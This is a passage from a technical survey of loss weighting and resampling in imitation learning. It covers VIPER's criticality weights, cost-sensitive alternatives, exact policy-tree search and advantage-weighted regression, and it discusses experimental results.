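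The bank comparison may also favour resampling because of the number of updates. An and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller group and trained for five passes through the data. If they repeated examples until the groups were equal, the resampled network got about 77% more updates than the weighted one. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of updates and tune the learning rate separately for each.

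### When weights fade

Loss weights change which training examples a model gets wrong, but a large network can often fit every example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this case by training a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights strongly affected the network's predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images it labelled "dog" had no clear relationship to them.

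The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of random seeds when the weighting was fixed. This comparison slightly overstates how completely the effect of the weights fades, because the 82% is based on majority votes over nine seeds. Voting removes much of the random variation, so we would expect agreement well above 78% if the weights had no effect.

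The standard classification loss explains the fading. Let m be the gap between the network's scores for the correct and the wrong label. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight of w turns it into

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by ln 256, or about 5.5. A network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making all the gaps larger. A reduction of 5.5 matters when the gap is 10 but hardly matters when it is 1,000. Earlier theory by Soudry and others shows that training a linear model approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and that boundary depends only on where the examples lie.

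Resampling doesn't avoid this problem, because repeating an example doesn't change where it lies. Leaving examples out, however, has a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not correct the imbalance. Rejection sampling could therefore have a lasting effect where loss weighting does not, as long as the same examples stay out throughout training. But part of that effect would come from having less information about the states left out.

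L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, probably because it stops the gaps from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, though the reason is less clear. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore any. Byrd and Lipton point out that controlling the weights' effect through the strength of the L2 penalty would be odd, since there is no obvious way to choose the right strength.

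Stopping training early is the simpler remedy. In one experiment, BERT, a language model, was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme loss weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so the weights would still have an effect when ordinary fine-tuning ends.

Later work has mostly explained the finding. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain it formally in terms of margins and the solutions gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training runs for a finite number of steps, the effect of weights on generalisation depends partly on how they change the margin.

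The formula also suggests that the choice of loss matters. If the loss fell in proportion to 1/m instead of e^(−m), a weight of w would give w/m = 1/(m/w), so a weight of 256 would have the same effect as dividing the gap by 256, however large the gap became. This argument rests only on the formula, but it suggests that fading is partly a property of the usual loss and not of large networks as such.

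In imitation learning, the effect of weighting is most likely to fade when a large network trains for a long time on a fixed set of consistent demonstrations. Human demonstrations often pair nearly identical situations with different actions, which makes them harder to fit exactly. SCRIM achieved its gains with neural networks, so weights can matter in practice.

### Replacing a sampling rule with a loss

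Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) show in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that resampling, which changes the data, is closely related to loss weighting, which changes the objective. They study prioritised experience replay, a method for training Q-networks that draws past experiences more often when the network's error on them is large.

Let δ be the error on one example. The gradient of the squared loss ½δ² with respect to the network's output is δ, while the gradient of the absolute loss |δ| is just the sign of δ. If we draw examples in proportion to |δ| and use the absolute loss, the average gradient is

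Σ |δᵢ| · sign(δᵢ) / Σ |δᵢ| = Σ δᵢ / Σ |δᵢ|.

This points in the same direction as Σ δᵢ / N, the average gradient of the squared loss with uniform sampling.

Suppose two examples have errors of 1 and 9. With uniform sampling and the squared loss, the gradient is either 1 or 9, and averages 5. With prioritised sampling and the absolute loss, the larger error comes up 90% of the time, but the gradient is always 1. Multiplying this gradient by the average priority of 5 makes it 5 on every draw. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this combination has the lowest variance of any with the same average gradient.

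More generally, a loss L₂ with sampling priority p matches a loss L₁ with uniform sampling whenever

gradient of L₁ = (p / average p) · gradient of L₂

for every example. A new sampling rule can therefore change what the network learns. If we draw examples in proportion to |δ| but keep the squared loss, we are in effect minimising |δ|³. Suppose the same action has a return of 0 nine times and 10 once. The squared loss gives the correct average of 1, but the cubed loss gives 2.5 because it puts more emphasis on the outlier.

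VIPER's weight doesn't distort the loss like this, because it doesn't depend on the student's error. Resampling by the weight is equivalent to sampling uniformly and multiplying each example's loss by the weight.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the equivalence by comparing a sampling rule with a loss designed to match it under uniform sampling. They found no meaningful difference between the two on five simulated robot tasks. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, the original algorithm scored 6,438, the sampling version 7,856 and the loss version 8,266, with overlapping confidence intervals for the last two. The improvement therefore seems to have come from changing the average gradient, which the loss can do without resampling.

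The results were different on Atari games, where the sampling version improved scores by an average of 53% over ordinary prioritised replay across ten games, and the loss version by only 4.5%. The median change was +25% for the sampling version and −9% for the loss version. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that prioritised sampling helps more when rewards are rare or delayed. The two versions also don't match exactly in practice, because the sampling rule uses each example's error from the last time it was sampled, which may be out of date.

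### Weighting tokens in language models

Language models learn from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which is a form of behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the usual loss gives every token in the demonstration equal weight.

Loss weighting is the natural choice here because a model processes all the tokens of an answer together. Changing their weights takes almost no extra computation, whereas drawing tokens separately would mean processing the same earlier text many times. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) drops the loss on steps that a critic judges harmful, and notes that weights of 0 and 1 only require changing the mask that training programs already use to skip parts of the text.

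Many recent methods compute their weights from the model's predictions. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) divides them into methods based on the probability of the demonstrated token and methods based on entropy, and *PriFT* (2026) lists several examples of each. Neither quantity measures how much harm an error would do. For example, a model may split its probability almost evenly between "so" and "therefore" where either would do, and assign high probability to one digit where a wrong digit would ruin the whole calculation.

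Weights of this kind can still be useful. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with DFT, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, raised average accuracy from 15.9% before fine-tuning to 31.6%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from fine-tuning itself.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, estimate the cost of an error directly. They start with maths problems that the model already solves. For each token in the solution, they substitute the model's second and third most likely choices in turn and let the model finish each version. They count a token as critical if both versions end in a wrong answer. They fine-tune the model on the critical tokens alone, which are usually less than 12%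 of the total.

Ruan and colleagues compared this with choosing the same share of tokens by entropy. The table shows average accuracy over eleven maths benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | DFT | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 38.7 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
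| OLMo2-7B | 39.7 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

Critical tokens beat high-entropy tokens on all five models, by 1.4 to 5 points. If the two methods were equally good, critical tokens would win on all five about 3% of the time. The size of the benefit is less certain because the table includes no repeated training runs. The gain of 0.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on LLaMA could easily be due to chance.

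Ruan and colleagues also tried different definitions of a critical token on Qwen2.5-7B, which correspond closely to the formulas for Q-values. Because the original solution is correct, each substitute token costs either 0 or 1. Requiring both substitutes to fail uses the smaller cost, like the gap between the best and second-best actions, and gave 59.2%. Requiring only one to fail uses the larger cost, like VIPER's gap to the worst action, and gave 57.2%. Adding the two costs, like using the gap to the average, gave 56.3%. All three did better than the 52.8% from training on every token. They think the looser definitions dilute the training signal by including less decisive tokens.

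Giving tokens a weight of zero removes them from the loss, which is closer to leaving out examples than to down-weighting them. We therefore expect the effect to fade less with long training, and the models trained for only three passes anyway.

The main limitation for imitation is that each model learned from its own correct answers rather than from a separate teacher's. Ruan and colleagues also trained other models on solutions from Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, training on the critical tokens again did better than training on all tokens. For OLMo2-7B, the gain was 4.8 points, but they had to select tokens by how much an earlier round of critical-token training had raised their probability, because OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B divide text into tokens differently.

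### Weighting an agent's steps

A language-model agent acts through a series of steps, such as calls to a calendar or email program. *JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weights these steps by whether the student already gets them right. At each step, the student proposes an action and a stronger model judges it. If the judge rejects the action, the expert's action replaces it. The expert also labels every state the run reaches, as in DAgger. In training, steps with rejected actions have a weight of 1, and steps with accepted actions have a weight between 0 and 1.

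On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in mobile apps, a 9-billion-parameter student did best when accepted steps had a weight of 0. Compared with equal weights, its success rate rose from 77.5% to 78.7% on tasks with familiar tools and from 66.2% to 69.8% on tasks with new ones. A 2-billion-parameter student did best with a weight of 0.5, improving from 38.3% to 40.9% with familiar tools and from 21.9% to 23.3% with new ones. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's reasoning may be poor even when its action is acceptable, so copying the expert on those steps still helps.

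On AutomationBench, which covers office software, the results are identical with and without weighting. The clearest gain there came from how the data was collected. With equal weights, letting the judge decide when the expert steps in raised success on familiar tasks to 28.5%, from 21.0% with a one-round version of DAgger that mixes in the expert at random.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) uses a similar rule, with a weight of 1 for the agent's incorrect turns and 0.1 for its correct ones. Weights like these depend on whether the student makes a mistake but not on how serious the mistake is, so a wrong action that wastes one step counts as much as one that deletes the user's files. The weights used by Ruan and colleagues reflect how serious an error is but not how likely the student is to make it.

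A student's expected loss depends on both, so a weight that combined them might work better than either alone. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) combines them by defining critical tokens as those that decide the final answer and that the model is unusually uncertain about, but it uses these tokens for reinforcement learning, not imitation.

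## What one weight per state cannot express

Each weight in the previous sections is a single number for a state or token, and it stays the same whichever wrong action the student takes. In most tasks, some wrong actions are far worse than others, and a single number can't express this difference, however accurate it is.

### Charging every mistake as the worst one

With two actions, the criticality weight times the 0-1 loss equals the true cost, as long as the teacher takes the better action. If the teacher takes an action worth 5 when the other is worth 8, the weight is 5 − 5 = 0, but the true cost of disagreeing is −3. With zero weight, the state has no effect on training, even though the student could do better than its teacher there.

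With three or more actions, the product is only an upper bound on the student's loss. In a state with Q-values of 100, 98 and 10, a student that takes the second action loses 2, but the weight counts this mistake as a loss of 90.

This can waste a small tree's splits. Suppose half the states in a node have these Q-values and the other half have the first two swapped. A test that separates the two halves raises the average Q-value of the chosen action by 1. If the Q-values were 100, 10 and 10 instead, with the same swap, the test would raise it by 45. With VIPER's weights, CART gives the test the same score in both cases, because the two halves have different labels and every state has a weight of 90.

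### Left, right and down

The small constructed task in the VIPER paper (Bastani et al.) shows how much this can matter. We use its smallest interesting version, with k = 3 and T = 12 in the paper's notation. The student starts in the middle of a row of positions numbered from −3 to 3 and can go left, right or down. Down is available only at position −2 and leads to a goal worth 12. Position 3 is worth 12 − α, where α is between 0 and 1, and position −3 is a dead end worth nothing. The episode ends when the student reaches either reward or tries an unavailable action.

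The teacher heads for the goal, so it goes left at positions −1, 0, 1 and 2, and down at −2. It can reach the goal in time from all five positions, so each is worth 12.

| Position | Teacher's action | Cost of left | Cost of right | Cost of down | Criticality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | down | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| −1 | left | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | left | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
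| 2 | left | 0 | α | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | 12 | α | 48 | |

Going right usually does not reduce the reward, because the teacher would turn around and still reach the goal. The two end positions have a weight of zero, since no action there changes the reward.

Suppose the student is a tree with a single leaf, so it must take the same action in every state. In a vote weighted by criticality, left gets 48, down gets 12 and right gets 0, so the student goes left into the dead end and earns 0. Right has the lowest summed cost, and it earns 12 − α.

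Because all five weights are equal, resampling has no effect here, and VIPER does the same as DAgger. Other weights wouldn't help either, because the teacher doesn't choose Right at any of the five positions, so Right would still receive no votes.

The table counts each position once, but VIPER would also fail on the states it collects. In the first round, the teacher passes through positions 0, −1 and −2. These give left two votes and down one. A student that always goes left passes through the same three positions, so later rounds add nothing new. An unlucky random draw could give down more votes, but always going down also earns 0. The costs over these three states sum to 12 for left, 0 for right and 24 for down, so right is again the best choice.

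We calculated these sums ourselves. The theorem that Bastani and colleagues prove with this task is correct, but it covers only the 0-1 loss and the true cost, not VIPER's weighted loss. Averaged over the 12 steps of each policy's own run, the true cost is 1 for left and α/12 for right, while the weighted loss is 1 for left and 3 for right. Like the 0-1 loss, the weighted loss is lower for left, the worse policy.

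The example depends on the student being extremely small. A tree that tests only whether the position is below −1.5 can match the teacher everywhere.

### One weighted copy per action

In 2004, Abe, Zadrozny and Langford published a way to include the cost of every action while still using resampling. Applied to imitation, it works as follows:

1. Make one copy of each state for every available action, and label each copy with its action.
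2. Give the copy labelled a the weight Q(s,a) − min Q(s,·), which is how much better a is than the worst action.
3. Resample the copies by weight, or pass the weights to the learner directly.

Whatever action the student takes in a state, it gets one copy right and all the others wrong. Its weighted error in that state is the total weight of the copies minus the weight of the one it got right, or

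(a constant for the state) − Q(s, π(s)).

Because the constant doesn't depend on the student, the student with the lowest weighted error also has the lowest total cost, and the translation theorem applies without any upper bound.

In the example, the expanded dataset gives left a weight of 48 and down 12, as in the earlier vote, and gives right 60 − α, so right wins. VIPER's training set keeps only the copies from this dataset that have the teacher's label, which removes all the evidence in favour of right.

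The method needs no new data because VIPER already looks up every action's Q-value to find the lowest one. The dataset grows by a factor equal to the number of actions, but the resampled set can stay the same size.

The expanded dataset should also be less sensitive to errors in the Q-values. If a teacher's network badly underrates one action, VIPER raises the penalty for every mistake in that state. In the expanded dataset, the copies for the other actions all gain the same extra weight, so those actions compare with each other as before, and only the underrated action looks worse than it should.

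One disadvantage is that copies of the same state now have conflicting labels, which makes random draws less reliable. With α = 0.5, right has about 50% of the total weight in the example and left about 40%. Left would be drawn more often than right in about 15% of samples of 100 draws, and in less than 0.1% of samples of 1,000. This can't happen if the weights are applied directly instead of through sampling.

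CART may also overcorrect. In the earlier node with Q-values of 100, 98 and 10, separating the two halves now improves the Gini impurity by only 0.00006, compared with 0.5 for the test that saves 45 per state. Separating the halves truly saves 45 times less than that test, but it improves the impurity almost 8,000 times less. CART could therefore neglect splits that save a little in each of many states.

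As far as we know, nobody has compared this expansion with VIPER's weights on extracted policies. The experiment would be easy to run, because it needs only a different dataset for the same tree learner.

*Cost-Sensitive Multi-Class Classification*, by Cortes, provides an R package for several related methods that accepts a separate cost for every label of every example. One method trains a classifier for each pair of labels and lets them vote, which requires 36 classifiers for nine actions. Another trains a model to predict the cost of each label. These methods suit people who only want good decisions, but they produce several models instead of one readable tree.

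### Learning from the expert's cost-to-go

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) extended DAgger to use the cost of each action four years before VIPER. Its example is a learner driving near the edge of a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that counts only disagreements with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

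Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current student up to a randomly chosen time step. In the first round, the expert does this instead.
2. Try some action in the state it has reached.
3. Let the expert finish the task, and record the total cost from that point on, called the cost-to-go.
4. Add the state, the action and the cost-to-go to the dataset, and fit a new student to all the data so far.

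If the cost-to-go of every action is known, fitting the student means minimising

Σᵢ Q̂ᵢ(π(sᵢ)),

where Q̂ᵢ is the cost vector for state sᵢ. If each state comes with the cost of only one action, Ross and Bagnell suggest training a model to predict the cost-to-go of any action and having the student take the action with the lowest prediction.

Collecting the data this way takes many episodes because each one gives the cost of only one action. In the Pong experiment, VIPER ran 800 episodes and got a label for every state in them. AggreVaTe would get only 800 examples from the same number of episodes. It also needs an expert that can take over in the middle of an episode. However, a teacher with a Q-network can supply the whole cost vector without extra episodes, as it already does for VIPER.

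The guarantee is that, after many rounds,

shortfall ≤ T · ε,

where ε is the lowest average cost that any available student achieves on the collected states. This has the same form as Q-DAGGER's bound but uses the true cost of the student's action instead of the worst possible cost. In the left-right-down task, always going right costs at most α on any run, so the bound is α, which is exactly how far that policy falls short.

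Like Q-DAGGER's, this guarantee doesn't cover CART. The version that predicts costs also has a weaker bound of 2√|A| · T · √ε, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is now the squared prediction error. With three actions, 12 steps and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 4.2, while the first bound would be 0.12 for the same value of ε. Ross and Bagnell's case for AggreVaTe is theoretical, so we can't tell from it how large the gain would be for small trees.

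They also describe a case where the method fails. An expert can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. No available student can stay on the narrow road, but some can drive the safe one. Suppose the longer road costs 2 more and falling off costs 100. At the fork, the narrow road is assigned a cost of 0 and the safe road 2. Both figures assume that the expert takes over after the choice, so the student chooses the narrow road and falls.

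The exact identity between costs and shortfall sums the costs over the states the student visits, so it avoids this error. That sum is 100 for the narrow road and 2 for the safe one. Training, however, sums the costs over a fixed set of collected states. If the set contains states on the narrow road, their cost counts against every student, including those that would never go there. The choice at the fork then depends only on the costs at the fork. VIPER's weights have the same problem, since they also assume that the teacher takes over.

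An older algorithm, SEARN, avoids this by using the current student's cost-to-go instead of the expert's. Ross and Bagnell say this can be impractical in imitation learning, and that people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's cost-to-go.

Stating the right objective is easier than making CART optimise it. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) studies when an overloaded language-model service should give users lower-quality answers, and copies an optimal policy for this into a decision tree. Its stated aim is to minimise the cost of the tree's actions, weighted by how often each state occurs. But the fitting step it describes gives CART only the optimal action in each state and the state's frequency. CART would then minimise frequency-weighted disagreement with the optimal policy, regardless of the cost of each wrong action.

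### Choosing splits by the total value of the actions

A tree learner can use the cost vectors directly if it scores each split by the total value of the best single action on each side. These trees, called policy trees, come from research on assigning treatments to people, where each person has an estimated outcome under every treatment. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) contains an exact search for the best tree of a given depth. In imitation, states replace people, actions replace treatments, and Q-values replace outcomes.

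Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, describe the search as a recursion. Let R(d, N) be the highest total value that a tree of depth d can achieve on a set of states N. For a single leaf, the search adds up the values of each action over N and picks the highest sum. For a deeper tree,

R(d, N) = max over all splits of [R(d − 1, left side) + R(d − 1, right side)].

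In the left-right-down task, the sums for a single leaf are 48, 60 − α and 12, so the search picks right.

Unlike CART, this search considers what later splits can achieve before it chooses an earlier one. A greedy learner could use the same score, but as with counting errors, the score would often show no gain from a split that helps only when followed by another.

The search quickly becomes slow. With 2,000 states and 10 continuous features, there are about 20,000 ways to make the first split, and each requires a search for the best trees on both sides. The 2018 algorithm has an approximate version that tries only every A-th split point.

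Cussens and colleagues keep the search exact but skip splits that can't win. If some states move from one side of a split to the other, the total value can increase by at most

Σ (max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)),

where the sum runs over the states that moved. If the best tree found so far is already better than this allows, the algorithm skips the new split. With an optimal teacher, the terms in this sum are VIPER's criticality weights. Here a loose bound only makes the search slower, whereas in VIPER it changes which tree the learner prefers.

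Their program also stores trees it has already found for a given set of states. It was nearly 50 times faster than the standard implementation, but the simulations used only 500 to 2,000 examples, 5 or 10 features, two or three actions and trees of depth 2 or 3. A tree of depth 3 has at most 15 nodes, so the 769-node tree that played Pong perfectly is far larger than any tree in these simulations. The speedup is relative to another exact search and doesn't measure how much better these trees would be than VIPER's at copying a policy.

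Exact search also optimizes the values it receives even when they are misleading. At position −2 in the left-right-down task, going right and going down both have a cost of 0. A tree with one test could go right at −2 and left everywhere else, for a total cost of 0 in the table. An agent following this tree would move back and forth between −2 and −1 until time ran out, and earn nothing.

The error comes from using the same Q-values at every time step, as VIPER does. Going right at −2 loses no reward only while the teacher still has time to come back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two-step delay would lower the return by about 0.24, which would break the tie. Choosing the teacher's action whenever Q-values are equal would also prevent the error. VIPER avoids this particular problem because it trains only on the teacher's actions.

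### Optimising the tree's own return

All of these methods evaluate an action by what the teacher would achieve afterwards. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) work without a teacher and search for the small tree whose own return is highest. Their method, OMDT, formulates the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

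The main variables x(s,a) are the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The program maximises

Σ x(s,a) · (expected reward of a in s),

with two groups of constraints. One requires the visits to be consistent, so that the policy leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere, after discounting. The other requires the policy to be a tree of the chosen size. Each test uses one feature and one threshold, each leaf has one action, and x(s,a) must be zero for any action that the tree doesn't take in s.

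A standard solver keeps improving the tree while lowering an upper limit on how well any tree of that size could perform. When the tree's performance reaches that limit, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal. VIPER has no such check, so it cannot prove that its tree is optimal even when it is.

The method needs the probability and reward of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher. The method's running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the program. For tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, the program has about 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints.

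### The comparison with VIPER

Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 small tasks, with trees of depth 3 and three repetitions. VIPER's teacher was an optimal policy with Q-values calculated from the full model of the task, so poor Q-value estimates can't explain VIPER's failures. The table shows six of the tasks and our average over all 13. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the best policy of any size.

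| Task | States | Actions | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | 5 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 9 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
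| Average of all 13 | | | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Vos and Verwer write that OMDT wins on 11 of the 13 tasks after two hours, but three of those are ties at 1.00. OMDT was ahead on eight tasks and behind on two, one of them by only 0.01. It proved its tree optimal on seven. VIPER usually took around 35 minutes, but on tic-tac-toe it took 21 seconds and still did much better than OMDT did in two hours.

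The results don't suggest that the worst-case weight is VIPER's main problem. The XOR task has only two actions and an optimal teacher, so the weight is exact, yet VIPER scored just 0.34. Vos and Verwer point out that XOR is known to be hard for greedy tree learners, because neither of the two tests it requires is useful without the other. Inventory management has 100 actions, so the weight could be a very loose bound, but VIPER matched the optimal policy.

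On the 12×12 frozen lake, an agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy what the teacher does there. But an agent following VIPER's tree never reaches that part, and the remaining leaves are too few to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT's tree uses its leaves for the parts of the grid that an agent following it visits.

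Replacing VIPER's weight with the full cost vector might not fix this, because states on the right would still count in training. One could measure how much each part contributes by growing trees from the same collected states in three ways: with VIPER's weights, with one copy per action, and with an exact search over summed values. OMDT's score would then show how much more could be gained by dropping the teacher.

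### Later work on direct optimisation

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, try to make this kind of search faster by splitting it into rounds. Each round calculates the value of every state under the current tree and how often the tree visits it. It then searches for a new tree that maximises

Σ (visits to s) · Q(s, π(s)),

where Q assumes that the current tree acts afterwards. The visits and Q-values stay fixed during the search, which makes it much easier to divide among several processors. In effect, each round fits a policy tree to the student's own values instead of a teacher's. In the example with the two roads, a tree that keeps falling off the narrow road would give that road a low value, and the next tree could avoid it.

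Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches an optimal policy if a tree of the chosen size can represent one and every state has a positive weight. The proof therefore doesn't cover trees too small to represent an optimal policy, which are the students for which weighting matters most. Like OMDT, SPOT needs the full model of the task.

The SPOT paper compares SPOT with OMDT on nine tasks with a limit of one hour, but does not include VIPER. SPOT did better on five tasks and worse on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, worse on three and equally well on one, so the paper's claim that this version consistently outperforms OMDT is too strong. The paper highlights gains of 1,202% and 506%. The first is a real improvement in normalised return, from 0.05 to 0.64, but the second is only from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

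Both methods scored about −1.01 on tic-tac-toe after an hour. VIPER scored 0.80 on a task of the same size in Vos and Verwer's experiments, although the two papers may not normalise scores the same way.

Direct optimisation doesn't always require a full model. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, which trains a tree from simulated experience without a teacher. DTPO usually finishes within two hours, while VIPER can take eight. But VIPER spends most of that time training the neural network it copies, so the comparison is much less favourable to DTPO when a good network already exists.

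Some recent comparisons also label a different method "VIPER". In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), the teacher has no Q-values, so the "VIPER" baseline weights each state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores, a change the paper discloses. If those scores were Q-values, the gap would be the cost of the least harmful mistake, so the baseline would understate the cost of most errors, whereas VIPER's original weight overstates it. Outperforming this baseline is therefore weak evidence about VIPER's own weight.

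These alternatives matter less for larger trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers in most environments. They did much worse than their teachers on two simulated running and walking robots, probably because even 1,024 leaves were too few. In a lunar landing task, the tree did much better than a perfect copy of its teacher would have, possibly because the teacher had overfitted.

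## How weighting changes what the student reproduces

So far we have mostly judged students by the reward they earn. People also train students to predict or explain the teacher's actions, and weighting that raises a student's reward can make it less useful for these purposes. How much less useful depends on what is weighted and on how well the student could have matched the teacher without weighting.

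### Weights on states and weights on actions

Suppose that in a given state, a teacher chooses action a 70% of the time and action b 30%. Human drivers vary like this, and so do networks that sample their actions. A student minimizes the usual loss, −log π, by giving a and b probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose the examples from one state show one action 7 times and another 3 times. Weighting each example by 20 turns these counts into 140 and 60, which is the same ratio, so the student's ideal answer doesn't change. The same is true of any weight that depends only on the state, provided the weight isn't zero and the student can treat each state separately.

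A weight that depends on the action does change the answer. If examples of a have a weight of 1 and examples of b have a weight of 4, the student learns to choose b with probability

(0.3 × 4) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63.

A student that must always take the same action switches from a to b.

It isn't always obvious whether a method's weight depends only on the state or also on the action. VIPER's weight, V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in that state, depends only on the state. Replacing V(s) with the Q-value of the recorded action gives more weight to the teacher's better actions when the teacher takes different actions in the same state.

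SCRIM's score also depends on the recorded action, since it measures how much harm a small error around that action could do. The theory behind it assumes an expert who always acts the same way in a given state, but people don't. Ciftci and colleagues show two successful demonstrations of cube stacking. The average score is low for the one that leaves the cube in the centre of its support and high for the one that leaves it barely balanced on the edge. Weighting by the score gives the second demonstration more weight, so the student may learn to place cubes near the edge more often. Weighting still raised the success rate in stacking, so any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit.

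The choice of labels can distort the teacher's behavior more than the weights do. If we label each state with the teacher's most probable action, a 70/30 split between two actions becomes 100/0 before any weighting. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* treats the policy that always takes the most probable action as a separate teacher, and the paper's guarantee covers only that teacher. The most probable action may not be the most valuable, so this teacher can earn more or less reward than the original network.

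### Advantage-weighted imitation

Some methods shift the probabilities on purpose, to get a student that is better than its teacher. They use the advantage of an action,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which is the cost of the action with the sign reversed. V(s) here averages over the teacher's own choices, so actions better than the teacher's average have a positive advantage.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derives the weight from a constrained problem. In each state, we look for the probabilities π that maximise the average advantage while staying close to the teacher's probabilities μ:

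maximise Σ π(a) A(a), subject to Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/μ(a)) ≤ ε.

The sum in the constraint is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Attaching a multiplier β to this constraint and λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then setting the derivative for each action to zero, gives

A(a) − β(ln(π(a)/μ(a)) + 1) − λ = 0.

The solution is

π*(a) = μ(a) · exp(A(a)/β) / Z,

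where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can fit a student to π* by ordinary behaviour cloning if we multiply the loss on each recorded action by exp(A/β)/Z.

In the example, suppose b is worth 1.39 more than a. With β = 1, b gets four times the weight of a, and the student chooses b 63% of the time. With β = 2 this falls to 46%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 87%. *CAWR* (2025) notes that the weights all approach 1 as β grows, which brings back plain behaviour cloning.

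Implementations often leave out Z, as *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) does by using exp(A/β) alone. The total weight of a state is then proportional to its Z, which is 1.25 in the example and 1 in a state where all actions are equally good. Advantage weighting therefore also mildly favours states where the choice of action matters. If we used exp(Q/β) instead, each state's weight would also be multiplied by exp(V/β), and a state worth 3β more than another would get about 20 times the weight even if no decision there mattered. This may partly explain why *Advantage-Weighted Regression* found that advantages worked much better than plain returns.

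Advantage weighting has no effect when the teacher always takes the same action in any given state. That action's advantage is zero under the teacher's own values, so every weight is 1, whereas VIPER's weights still vary between states. Advantage weighting also can't introduce an action that the teacher never takes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this limit by replacing the recorded actions with better ones nearby and imitating those.

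In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, the teacher is a vision-language model that suggests actions from images, and its suggestions are sometimes plausible but wrong. Copying them blindly would make the student more confident in the mistakes and less likely to query the teacher in similar states. The weights are based on advantages from a critic trained on the environment's rewards, so they can reduce the influence of bad advice even when the teacher has high confidence in it.

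### Removing the teacher's habits

Advantage weighting keeps some of the teacher's preferences, since the weight multiplies the teacher's probability. Zadrozny (2005), in *One-Benefit Learning*, removes them. Each record contains a situation x, the action y that someone took and the benefit b that followed, with no information about the alternatives. The weight is

b / P(y|x),

where P(y|x) is the probability that the record-keeper's policy chose y in situation x.

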